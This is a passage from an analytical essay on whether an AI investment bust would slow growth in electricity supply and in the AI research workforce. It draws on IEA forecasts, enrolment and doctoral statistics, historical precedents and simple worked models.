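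Their share of the growth is larger but still modest. Data centres added 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh increase in total demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Without them, demand would have grown by about 2.7% instead of 3%. China's demand alone rose by roughly 460 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used that year. Transport contributed over 10% of world growth, slightly more than data centres did. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that demand from electric vehicles grew by 38%, but that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main sources of growth.

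The next few years should look similar. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026) reports an IEA forecast that world demand will grow by roughly 1,100 TWh a year and reach 33,600 TWh in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA, in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh by then. If data centres' electricity use stayed at its 2025 level, world demand in 2030 would be about 515 TWh lower. It would have grown by 3.2% a year instead of 3.6%, which is still faster than the 2.8% average between 2014 and 2024. The world would reach 33,600 TWh about half a year later.

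The other sources of growth have little to do with AI. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports that the IEA expects electricity use to more than triple in transport by 2035, and to rise by about 35% in buildings and about a quarter in industry. Rising temperatures add to demand because people buy air conditioners. An AI bust would not invalidate these forecasts, though some may be too high for other reasons.

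China offers a weak test of whether electricity demand would keep growing with less investment in data centres. The IEA (2026) notes that Chinese officials, including the president, warned against overinvestment in data centres, and that developers cancelled many projects. The IEA still expects Chinese electricity demand to grow by 5.5% in 2026, up from 5.2% in 2025, because of factories and electric cars. The test is weak because data centres used only about 1% of China's electricity to begin with. But their share is similarly small in most of the world, so demand is likely to keep growing in most other countries too, even if developers cancel projects there.

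### The United States and its data-centre regions

In the United States, by contrast, data centres accounted for around half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025. National demand grew by 2%, more than three times the average rate of the previous decade. Without data centres, it would have grown by about 1%, and a cold winter caused some of that. Data centres used about 185 TWh in 2024, over 4% of the country's electricity, according to the IEA, which expects them to account for nearly half of American demand growth up to 2030.

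American electricity supply depends partly on the AI cycle. Demand in advanced economies had stagnated for 15 years before its recent rise, so American utilities have no strong earlier growth trend to return to. AI has also delayed the closure of old power stations. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has pushed to postpone the retirement of coal plants to meet demand from data centres. If that demand disappeared, some of those plants would presumably close on their original schedule, and total capacity would grow more slowly.

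Data centres use a large share of the electricity in a few regions. The Electric Power Research Institute estimates that they used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023. Ireland's statistics office reports that their share there rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. Utilities in these regions plan new lines and power plants largely around data centres, so an AI bust would badly disrupt those plans.

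Texas has the clearest record of how quickly such plans can grow. Companies that want to connect a large new load to the state's grid join a queue while engineers study whether the grid can take it. In December 2024 the queue stood at 63 gigawatts, about three quarters of it data centres. It had reached 130 gigawatts four months later and over 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The highest demand recorded in Texas is 85 gigawatts, so building a tenth of the requested load could raise peak demand by about 27%.

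The hypothesis that growth in electricity supply depends on AI locally but not worldwide seems mostly right. The United States falls between the two, with AI driving about half of its growth. Losing the growth that depends on AI would matter less to an AI laboratory than it might seem, because much of that growth exists to serve AI companies. If half of those companies cancelled their projects, the rest would have less new capacity to choose from but far fewer competitors for it.

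### What sets the pace

Companies can finish a data centre in two or three years, but the equipment and connections that power it often take longer. The IEA reports average lead times of two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines. In many jurisdictions, the wait for a grid connection can reach five to ten years. Money is less of a constraint. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant, so its owners can afford a high price for electricity if that gets the chips running sooner.

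WAM's *IEA* (2026) reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting to connect to grids worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The IEA thinks that grids could accept up to 1,600 gigawatts of this in the near term with better use of existing lines and more flexible connections. Under a flexible connection, a customer gets power sooner but agrees to use less when the grid is short of power.

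A bust would shorten the queues quickly, partly because developers often request power in several places and build in only one. In 2025, when the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they had requested, whether or not they used it, requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A similar drop after a bust could look like a collapse in electricity investment even if no developer had cancelled a project they meant to build.

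AI money matters most to the energy industry through turbines. Worldwide turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, attributes the surge to general growth in demand and electrification, combined with data centres in some regions. The IEA also compared the share prices of energy and AI companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It found no general boost to energy companies, because AI demand is too small, but the shares of turbine and electrical equipment makers had become more closely tied to AI.

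Some developers have turned to generating their own power rather than wait for a grid connection. Kauf estimates that the pipeline of gas projects at American data-centre sites totals 47 gigawatts, but satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in load, so it must install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, and its developer would join the same queue for turbines as the utilities.

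Money does even less to speed up permits. A long transmission line needs approval from many authorities and landowners, any of whom can delay it. Developers proposed SunZia, a line to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and only began building it in 2023. An AI boom or bust would have made little difference to that delay.

Political resistance, by contrast, has grown with the boom. Opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in all but one of the 41 ballot measures mentioned earlier. A 2025 Texas law makes large new customers disclose duplicate requests and lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. At least 37 states offer data centres tax breaks, which legislators could withdraw if opposition grows.

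A bust would probably calm this opposition, since fewer people would have a data centre planned near their homes. But laws can remain in force after the opposition that led to them has faded. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019, and its recent call for applications offers only 200 megawatts of extra capacity. If American towns adopted similar rules during the boom, laboratories could be short of sites years after electricity had become plentiful.

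### Solar panels and batteries in their own slumps

The long-trend view of energy depends heavily on solar panels and batteries, which have been getting cheaper for decades. Both industries have gone through their own slumps, and in both, prices fell fastest after a boom ended.

Solar panel prices stopped falling in the mid-2000s because generous subsidies in Germany and Spain had created a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels. Polysilicon cost more than $400 a kilogram at its peak in 2008. New factories opened just as the financial crisis began, and the price dropped below $100. By the next slump, from 2011 to 2013, manufacturers had built far more factories than they needed. Panel prices more than halved within two years, and well-known companies such as Solyndra, Q-Cells and Suntech went bankrupt. In 2023, even greater overcapacity in China cut panel prices roughly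 in half again.

Battery prices followed a similar course. The research firm BloombergNEF found that the average price of lithium-ion battery packs rose in 2022, for the first time since its survey began in 2010, because demand for electric cars had pushed up the price of lithium. Lithium prices then collapsed, and by 2024 packs cost $115 per kilowatt-hour, about a quarter less than two years earlier.

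These slumps mostly hurt profits. Solar panel installations were roughly flat in 2012 and soon rose again. Because manufacturers kept gaining experience throughout, we can't tell from the record whether costs fell with experience, as Wright's law holds, or simply with time. The record does show that an industry can lose a great deal of money while its product keeps getting cheaper. Both industries' main customers, such as utilities and car buyers, would mostly still be there after an AI bust.

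AI companies have a larger role in newer kinds of power. Technology companies signed about 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. Their agreements with developers of small modular nuclear reactors, which would be built from standard factory-made parts, grew from about 25 gigawatts to 45 gigawatts in a year. None of these reactors is expected to produce electricity before about 2030, and many of the agreements are conditional. An AI bust in 2027 could stop the projects before anyone learned whether such reactors become cheaper as more are built. That would hurt long-term growth in electricity supply, though the effect would take decades to notice.

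### Two precedents from the dot-com years

Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's demand for electricity before. In a 1999 article for Forbes, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and computers of all kinds used 13%. They thought half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade, and that the country would need to burn more coal. Investment analysts and politicians repeated the figures.

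Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation and found that it overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. Among other errors, it assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times the true figure. The same group later estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of American electricity. Computers never came close to using half of the grid's power, and fifteen years after the Forbes article, data centres used just under 2% of the country's electricity.

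Today's figures are better because the IEA starts from shipments of servers with known power ratings, and utilities can measure what a gigawatt-scale site uses. An eightfold error about present consumption is very unlikely. Forecasts are less reliable because demand depends on how quickly chips and software become more efficient. In 2020, Koomey and other researchers estimated that the world's data centres had increased their computing more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018 while using only about 6% more electricity.

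That saving may be hard to repeat, because much of it came from moving work out of companies' own inefficient server rooms into large cloud data centres. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* argues that AI laboratories already use efficient facilities, so they can no longer make this improvement.

The second precedent is a boom in building power plants. In the late 1990s, after many American states had opened their electricity markets to competition, independent companies ordered huge numbers of gas turbines. They expected demand to grow rapidly, and Huber and Mills had helped to make that seem plausible. Companies added around 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in the first half of the 2000s. But demand dipped in 2001, Enron's collapse frightened lenders, and gas became more expensive. NRG and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine in 2005.

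Their creditors lost money, but the plants remained. According to the US Energy Information Administration, combined-cycle plants, the more efficient kind, ran at only 35% of capacity on average in 2005. Once shale drilling made gas cheap, utilities used them to replace coal, and by 2015 the average was 56%. The overbuilding of 2000 became quite useful, but only after ten years and a change in the gas market that nobody had planned on.

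Turbine manufacturers fared worse, since a finished plant doesn't need another turbine. Orders collapsed and stayed low for years, and when they slumped again in 2017, General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. That history helps explain why manufacturers have been slow to add factories now and why the wait for a turbine is so long. Another bust would make them even more reluctant. Existing plants would keep running, but any later AI boom could start with even fewer turbine factories.

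### What a bust would leave behind

In the IEA's scenario for weak AI demand, the Headwinds Case, AI spreads more slowly, companies struggle to earn money from it, and local bottlenecks delay construction. The number of servers in data centres stops growing after 2030, and better efficiency offsets heavier use of existing servers. Their electricity consumption therefore levels off at around 700 TWh. The table compares this case with the agency's other cases from 2025.

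| IEA case | Data-centre use in 2035 | Share of world demand |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off (faster adoption, fewer bottlenecks) | Over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |
| Base | About 1,200 TWh | About 3% |
| High Efficiency | About 970 TWh | 2.6% |
| Headwinds | About 700 TWh | Under 2% |

Headwinds is milder than a bust. Its 700 TWh is over 40% more than data centres used in 2025, and it involves no sudden fall. In its 2026 update, the IEA kept the case but had it diverge from the Base Case somewhat later, because so much construction is already under way. The purpose-built AI data centres the agency tracks would have about 50 gigawatts of capacity in total, of which 17 gigawatts had been completed by September 2026. In a bust, it would be unclear what to do with the remaining 33 gigawatts.

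Other users would readily take some of that equipment. Kauf reports that a city of at least 100,000 people lies within 65 kilometres of all but two of the 21 large AI data centres that American developers are building. Lines and substations near a city can supply homes, factories and car chargers, and a transformer is valuable anywhere while the wait for a new one is two years or more. A half-finished building with a working grid connection would also be attractive to any AI company that still had money, because the connection is what takes longest to get.

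On-site gas plants that aren't connected to the grid would be harder to reuse. Owners could move the smaller generators, but a large plant in a remote place would have to join the queue for a grid connection or stand idle. The data-centre buildings suit few other purposes, since ordinary servers don't need so much power or cooling in so little space.

Households could pay for some of the stranded equipment. Suppose that data centres buy a quarter of a utility's electricity, and that half of the average bill covers the fixed costs of plants and lines. If the data centres closed and nobody replaced them, the other customers would have to cover those costs with three quarters of the sales:

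50% / 0.75 + 50% ≈ 117%.

Their bills would rise by about 17%. Kauf points out that growth in demand does not necessarily raise prices, because it can spread fixed costs over more sales, and a bust would spread those costs over fewer. Minimum payments like AEP Ohio's protect other customers as long as the data centre's owner stays solvent. Regulators who had seen bills jump after a bust might refuse to let utilities build ahead of demand for the next AI boom.

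### More compute from the same power

Even if a laboratory could get no new power at all, its compute could grow as it replaced old chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the computing power of leading AI chips per watt has doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview with entries up to September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40%. If a site's power P is fixed and a share u of it reaches the chips, its computing power is

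C(t) = u × P × e₀ × 1.4^t,

where e₀ is the number of operations per second that the first chips deliver per watt and t is the age difference in years between the first chips and their replacements.

Epoch AI finds that about 40% of an AI data centre's power goes to the GPUs, so a one-gigawatt site would have about 400 megawatts for them. An H100 draws about 700 watts and delivers up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second per watt, so the site could run around 570,000 of them and perform up to 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The next table shows what happens if the owner waits and replaces all the chips at once, or replaces a quarter of them every year.

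| Years after opening | All chips replaced that year | A quarter replaced every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| 2 | 2.0× | 1.3× |
| 3 | 2.7× | 1.8× |
| 4 | 3.8× | 2.5× |
| 5 | 5.4× | 3.5× |

When a site replaces its chips gradually, its computing power grows slowly at first because most of the chips are still old. From the fourth year on, it grows by the full 40% a year, although it stays below that of a site filled with the newest chips.

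The new chips may cost less than the old ones did. If operations per watt grow by a factor of 1.4 a year and operations per dollar by 1.49, the cost of filling the same site with new chips falls by about 6% a year after inflation (1.4 / 1.49 = 0.94). Replacing every chip after four years would then cost about 78% of the original chip bill, assuming the memory shortage of 2026 has passed. A laboratory with a flat budget could afford this, but one whose budget had halved would have to spread the replacement over more years.

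The world's stock of AI compute has been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, energy efficiency gains of 40% a year can explain about 28% of that growth (ln 1.4 / ln 3.3), and the rest required more power. A freeze on new power would therefore slow compute growth sharply but not stop it.

An old data centre may need rebuilding before it can use the new chips. The power density of AI servers increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. An owner could keep the site's total power the same by installing fewer racks, but each rack would need much stronger cooling and wiring. The 40% rate is also based on the theoretical peak performance of leading chips, and it comes from years when AI money paid for their design. If efficiency took twice as long to double after a bust, it would improve by 18% a year,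 and replacing all the chips after four years would double the site's compute instead of nearly quadrupling it.

A bust might also weaken the reason for replacing old chips early. While power is scarce, an old chip takes up electricity that a better one could use, so replacing it early makes sense. If cancelled projects left spare power, owners would run old chips until they broke. Anyone who could still afford new chips could then increase total compute by adding them beside the old ones.

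### Evidence to watch for

Growth in American electricity demand outside data centres would directly show how far national supply depends on AI. That demand grew by about 1% in 2025. If it kept growing at least that fast for several years after an AI bust, utilities would have a reason to keep building, and the long-trend view would apply to the United States nearly as well as to the world. A return to the near-stagnation of the 2010s would mean that AI had been responsible for most of the lasting growth.

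Turbine makers' order books would show something similar sooner. Utilities now wait about five years for a turbine, so when an AI company cancels an order, another buyer could take its place at the front of the queue. If utilities took those places and the wait stayed long, that would show the factories didn't depend on AI orders. If the wait fell to a year or two, manufacturers would probably start closing production lines, as they did after the last bust.

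The useful measure of local supply is the capacity that utilities connect each year, which is much smaller than the capacity that developers request. Announcements are a poor substitute. OpenAI's Stargate programme should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Connections would take some years to reflect a bust, since lines and plants that utilities approved in 2026 will keep opening until about 2030. The plans that utilities file with their regulators would change sooner. If there were a bust, the insulation hypothesis predicts a wave of withdrawn plans in Virginia and Texas and little change elsewhere.

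## Whether trained people keep accumulating after a downturn

A bust would probably reduce the number of people doing AI research, but not necessarily the number who could do it, because laid-off researchers still know how to train models. It might also discourage students who would have become researchers five or ten years later. A forecast that treats talent as one quantity doesn't separate these effects.

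It helps to track three quantities. The stock is everyone of working age with the relevant skills. The flow is the number of graduates who join the stock each year, plus skilled immigrants if the forecast covers one country. The AI share is the fraction of the stock that works on AI, so

AI workforce = stock × AI share.

Suppose that after a bust the number of trained people keeps growing by 5% a year, but the share of them working in AI falls by a quarter. After three years there are 16% more trained people, but the AI workforce is 13% smaller (1.05³ × 0.75 = 0.87). Whether talent has kept accumulating therefore depends on whether the forecaster counts everyone with the training or only those working in AI.

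The number of people already trained in AI is very large compared with the number who finish a computer science doctorate each year. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) reports a Stanford count of 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States. Departments in the United States and Canada reported 1,909 new computer science doctorates in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. That is under 1% of the Stanford count, and many of those graduates don't work on AI. The Stanford count is broad, and a frontier laboratory would want to hire only a small fraction of the people in it. Still, most people in AI didn't enter the field last year with a new doctorate, so a few years with few graduates wouldn't empty it.

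### Students and doctorates after the dot-com boom

American computer science has already been through one bust in enrolment. At American departments that award doctorates, the number of new undergraduate majors fell from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in autumn 2007, according to Taulbee Survey data in the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008). The number of degrees fell later because students who had enrolled during the boom were still finishing. It dropped by 43% between 2003–04 and 2006–07, to 8,021.

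Student numbers took far longer to recover than the industry did. Chip sales stopped falling within a year of the crash, but Computerworld reports that these departments awarded 12,503 bachelor's degrees in 2012–13, still 12% fewer than in 2003–04. Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?* attributes the low student numbers to a belief that programming jobs would be automated or move offshore, although the job data contradicted that belief.

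The number of doctorates rose after the early 2000s, while undergraduate numbers were falling. American departments had awarded 1,000 to 1,100 doctorates a year in the early and mid-1990s, but only about 800 by the early 2000s, according to the Computing Research Association's *CRA Taulbee Trends* (2005). *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends* (Zweben, 2009) reports 1,877 for 2007–08 and describes production as being at peak levels, though its count is wider and includes computer engineering, Canada and a few information schools. Part of the reason may be that a doctoral stipend looks better when companies aren't hiring. Research grants also pay for many of the places, and they don't depend on what companies pay programmers.

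In the same survey, 135 of the 1,346 new doctoral graduates in 2007–08 who took known jobs in North America, or 10%, had specialised in AI. AI and machine learning are now the largest group of specialties among new doctoral graduates.

The AI winter of the late 1980s is harder to see in student numbers. Bachelor's degrees in computer science peaked at over 42,000 in 1986, then fell to about 25,000 a year for much of the 1990s. But most students due to graduate in 1987 had enrolled by 1983, when AI was still attracting heavy investment, so the winter can't have started the decline. Doctorates peaked as the winter was ending.

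Attendance at the main American AI conference, run by the association AAAI, fell from about 5,000 in the mid-1980s to less than half that by the early 1990s. Many of those who stopped coming had been selling expert systems or thinking of buying them, so the fall exaggerates the loss of researchers. Funding also shrank. The Pentagon's research agency began a large computing programme centred on AI in 1983, then cut the AI part sharply from 1987. The record is thin, but it suggests that the share of computer scientists working in AI fell while the total number of computer scientists kept growing.

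### Falling enrolment during an AI boom

Computer science enrolment fell in 2026 despite the AI boom, which suggests that student numbers don't simply follow the AI cycle. Undergraduate computer science enrolment at four-year colleges fell 12.4% that autumn, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026) puts the loss over two years at 18.4% for undergraduates and 27.1% for graduate students. After the dot-com boom, enrolment at the departments in the Taulbee Survey fell 49% in five years, or about 12.6% a year, so the 12.4% drop is about as steep as an average year of that decline. The new figures are preliminary, with data from only 46% of institutions.

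AI is partly responsible, because coding tools now do much of the work that companies used to give to new graduates. Unemployment among recent computer science graduates was already 7% in 2024. The number of international graduate students fell 4.3% in the year to spring 2026, and 9.2% at public four-year institutions (National Student Clearinghouse, 2026). KQED attributes the fall to disrupted visas and billions of dollars in cancelled research funding.

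Students interested in AI may still be studying related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse finds that they are moving towards applied, data-focused and health programmes, and engineering enrolment rose by more than 6% in autumn 2026. Los Angeles Times' *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026) describes Northwestern University's computer science department, which doubled its staff during the boom in majors. The number of new majors is now shrinking, but the department is so busy teaching AI to other students that it wants to hire three more professors. A psychology student with a minor in AI won't design the next training method, but a count of computer science majors also leaves out the physicists and electrical engineers who might.

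Doctoral programmes show the lag between entry and output very clearly. The table uses 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025.

| Computer science doctoral students | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New students | 1,446 | −15% |
| All students enrolled | 10,056 | +5% |
| Doctorates awarded | 1,351 | +16% |

In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the results are slightly worse for a larger sample of departments that includes related fields, with 12.8% fewer new doctoral students and 2.2% fewer doctoral students in total. In either sample, the smaller intake won't reduce the number of doctorates awarded until the early 2030s.

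Between 2022 and 2025, international applications to the 63 departments rose by 88% and domestic ones by 44%. Some of that increase probably comes from people applying to more places, but departments had no shortage of candidates, so lack of interest doesn't explain the smaller intake. Funding for places and trouble with visas are more likely causes, and neither would necessarily get worse in an AI bust.

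Even a long decline in computer science degrees would start from a high level. The number of four-year degrees rose about fivefold from 2008 to 2024, according to The Washington Post's *Fewer students choose computer science*. If it fell by half, universities would still award two and a half times as many as in 2008. The biggest classes are also recent, so most trained computer scientists are young and few will retire in the next decade or two.

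### Migration and the Chinese stock

The United States has relied on foreign researchers, and fewer are coming. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Fortune (2026) reports that more still enter than leave.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* looks at a much smaller elite, people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It sampled over 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 meeting.

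| NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

"Chinese-educated" here means that the author took a first degree in China. By this count the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from migration and China a net loss of 1,729. Carnegie compares where people studied with where they work now, so its figure includes people who moved ten years ago. Stanford counts recent moves, which is why it can show an 89% drop in arrivals while Carnegie shows a large American gain. A fall in arrivals can take a long time to show up in the total number of researchers in a country.

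China also trains many researchers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award over 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology and mathematics by 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. An American bust would therefore affect a smaller share of the world's talent than it would have in 2022. How much this protects AI progress depends on whether investors in China would keep funding AI after American investors stopped, which they might not do.

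### The cobweb model

Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, explained why employers complain of a shortage of engineers in one decade and engineers complain of a shortage of jobs in the next. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the model with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but training takes four years, so employers can only bid up the wages of existing engineers. The high wages attract students. When they all graduate four years later, wages fall and new students choose other fields. After another four years, there are too few engineers again. The model is named for the cobweb shape these steps trace on a supply and demand chart.

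Let x be the gap between the number of engineers and the number that would balance the market in the long run. In the simplest version, each four-year round turns a surplus into a shortage:

x(next round) = −k × x(this round).

The constant k is large if students respond strongly to wages and wages respond strongly to the number of engineers. The swings die out if k is below 1.

Suppose that a bust in 2027 cuts the number of AI specialists the market can support in the long run from 100 to 80, and that k is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. In 2027 there are 20 too many specialists. Low wages deter students, so by 2031 there are 70 specialists, 10 too few. By 2035 there are 85, 5 too many. If investment had recovered by 2031 and laboratories wanted 100 specialists again, they would find only 70, and the shortage would be a delayed effect of a bust that had already ended.

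The cobweb model exaggerates the swings, because it treats the whole workforce as if it were replaced every four years. Students also look further ahead than the model assumes. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen estimated a richer model of the engineering market, described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*. They found that the supply of engineers responds strongly to demand, but that students also consider how many others are already enrolled. Fewer people therefore rush into a crowded field, and supply swings less than the cobweb model predicts. In a 1988 thesis that extended Freeman's analysis to 1986, Syverson found that research spending and engineers' relative starting pay both had an important influence on enrolment.

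Looking ahead helps students only if they predict correctly, and those who avoided computer science after 2001 did not. Today's students have better reasons to worry about automation, which makes their reaction to a technical plateau hard to predict. If coding tools stopped improving, a computing degree might look safer and enrolment could recover. If the plateau led to layoffs across the technology industry, enrolment could fall faster, which is the only one of the two cases that the cobweb model covers.

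Immigration used to shorten the cycle. The National Academy of Engineering points out that employers can bring in foreign engineers in about a year instead of waiting for students to graduate. Arrivals of AI researchers have fallen by 89%, so American laboratories could rely on immigration much less after the next bust.

### How quickly a workforce would shrink

Ryoo and Rosen's model includes a simple accounting equation for the stock. If S is the number of researchers, d the fraction who leave each year and A the number who arrive, then

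S(next year) = (1 − d) × S(this year) + A.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 5% of whom leave each year, while 25 new people join. If a bust halves the number joining to 12.5 a year, the field has 95 + 12.5 = 107.5 people after one year, 114.6 after two and 121.4 after three. It has still grown by about a fifth, though it would have reached 157 people without the bust.

The field shrinks only if departures exceed arrivals, that is, if

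d > A / S.

With 100 people and 12.5 arrivals, the threshold is 12.5%. It falls as the field grows, and would be about 10% with 121 people. The table keeps arrivals at 12.5 in every row except the first.

| Departures each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, with 25 arrivals (no bust) | 120 | 139 | 157 | 500 |
| 5% | 107.5 | 115 | 121 | 250 |
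| 12.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 92.5 | 86.5 | 82 | 62.5 |
| 30% in the first year, then 5% | 82.5 | 91 | 99 | 250 |

A single wave of layoffs does little lasting damage. In the last row, the field loses almost a third of its people at once and is nearly back to its old size two years later. A persistently high departure rate does much more damage, so a decade of poor pay and cancelled projects is a greater concern for a forecaster than one quarter of heavy layoffs.

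But growth in the stock may not be enough to keep progress steady. In the second row, it slows from 7.5% in the first year to 5.9% in the third. Nobody has measured well how quickly new ideas in AI get harder to find, but if the rate is about 7% a year, as it was in chips, the larger workforce would be making slower progress by the second year.

The example also assumes that all researchers are equally useful. In a real bust, companies would try to keep their strongest researchers, but those researchers would also have the most offers elsewhere. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

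### Whether laboratories drain doctoral programmes

Some critics think the boom is already damaging the future supply of researchers. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, dcahn argues that large laboratories are depriving doctoral programmes of talent by offering students so much money that finishing looks impossible. The companies then assign nearly everyone to scaling up language models. If those models hit a limit, the people who might have found another approach would have spent years on language models instead. This would prolong the plateau, and a bust wouldn't immediately make up for the missing research.

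The essay gives no data, and the available counts don't fit it well. Doctorates are at a record high, and applications have soared. Industry took 60.4% of new doctorates in 2020, 54.8% in 2024, well into the boom, and 61.4% in 2025. Over a longer period, universities have taken a smaller share of new doctorates but a larger number. NCSES, the American government's statistics office for science and engineering, counted 206 of 391 new computer science doctorates (53%) with academic jobs other than postdoctoral posts in 2004, and 378 of 1,372 (28%) in 2024, an 83% increase in the number of people.

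The dot-com years support the claim better. In the decade to the early 2000s, the number of students entering doctoral programmes rose almost every year and total enrolment grew, but the number of doctorates awarded fell. Students may have left early for well-paid jobs or taken longer to finish, and we can't distinguish between these explanations using the survey's totals.

Professors may be leaving as well. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 90% of responding departments reported losing at least one faculty member in 2025, and the departments the survey follows over time lost 6.6% of their assistant professors. Some of those who left will have retired or moved to another university, and departments expect to hire 11.5% more assistant professors next year. But each professor who leaves takes away several future doctoral places, so losing professors would matter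 more than losing the same number of students.

The counts don't measure quality. If a few laboratories hired the best fifty students from a class of 1,900 each year, the counts would barely change, but those fifty could matter a great deal if breakthroughs come mostly from a few people. This seems to be the most defensible version of the claim and the hardest to test.

A bust would also reverse some of the drain from universities to industry. About 60% of new doctorates took academic jobs in 2003–04, when the technology industry was still weak. Zweben reports that only about 30% did four years later, because companies had started hiring again. If AI companies cut back, universities could presumably recruit people they can't afford now, including some who had learned in industry how to train large models. Universities' budgets would limit this hiring. Master's courses bring in a lot of money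 for computer science departments, and total enrolment in them fell by about 26% in 2025.

People who leave research can still be useful later. The National Academies mention physicists who couldn't find work in physics and moved into finance, where they kept using their mathematics. An AI researcher who spent five years improving software at a bank could probably return to research, though a bit out of date. Foreign researchers have less freedom to wait out a downturn. Nonresidents made up 64% of new computer science doctoral students in 2025, and an employee on the usual American skilled-worker visa generally has 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job. Many would take their skills to another country, so America would lose a larger share of its trained people than the world as a whole.

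### What a field can forget

Some knowledge belongs to a group and is lost when its members take separate jobs. In the 1980s, a factory in Tennessee made a secret material code-named Fogbank for American nuclear warheads. When the government wanted more of it around 2000, the factory had closed, most of the staff had left and the records were poor. Engineers spent years restoring production. They eventually learned that the old process had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known the impurity was important.

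A company can lose its accumulated experience quickly. The economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner and estimated in 2000 that the company lost nearly 40% of its experience each year unless new production replaced it. The next aircraft then took more hours to build, even though the workers who had moved to other jobs were no less capable.

A downturn should harm AI research less than aircraft production, because researchers publish papers and share code, and a saved model still works after its makers have left. The know-how for very large training runs is more at risk. Companies keep most of it secret, and much of it is judgement about which failures matter, which data to leave out and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together. A team that hasn't attempted such a run for five years would have to relearn a lot, perhaps on hardware that none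 of its members had used.

However, a small surviving group can preserve a great deal. Neural networks were unfashionable for much of the 1990s and 2000s, but a few university groups kept working on them with modest grants. When faster chips arrived, those groups trained many of the people who built today's systems. A handful of people can keep developing ideas in this way, but they can't keep practising on a gigawatt-scale data centre.

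### Research that runs on chips

The accounting so far counts only humans. METR's estimate that about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from its own AI gives a rough idea of what that leaves out. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 1.9. The speed-up is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so without AI assistance the rate would be about

1.9 − 0.72 ≈ 1.2.

If Anthropic lost all the compute that runs its AI assistants, its pace would fall by 38%, even if it kept every researcher. Losing half that compute would slow it by 19%, if the benefit is proportional to compute. In the worked example, the human workforce shrank by about as much after three years of 20% annual departures.

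These numbers are uncertain because outsiders can't check METR's estimate and the rates refer to benchmark scores, which Naam argues may overstate what AI does in real work. The benefit is also unlikely to be proportional, since a lab short of compute would drop its least useful work first.

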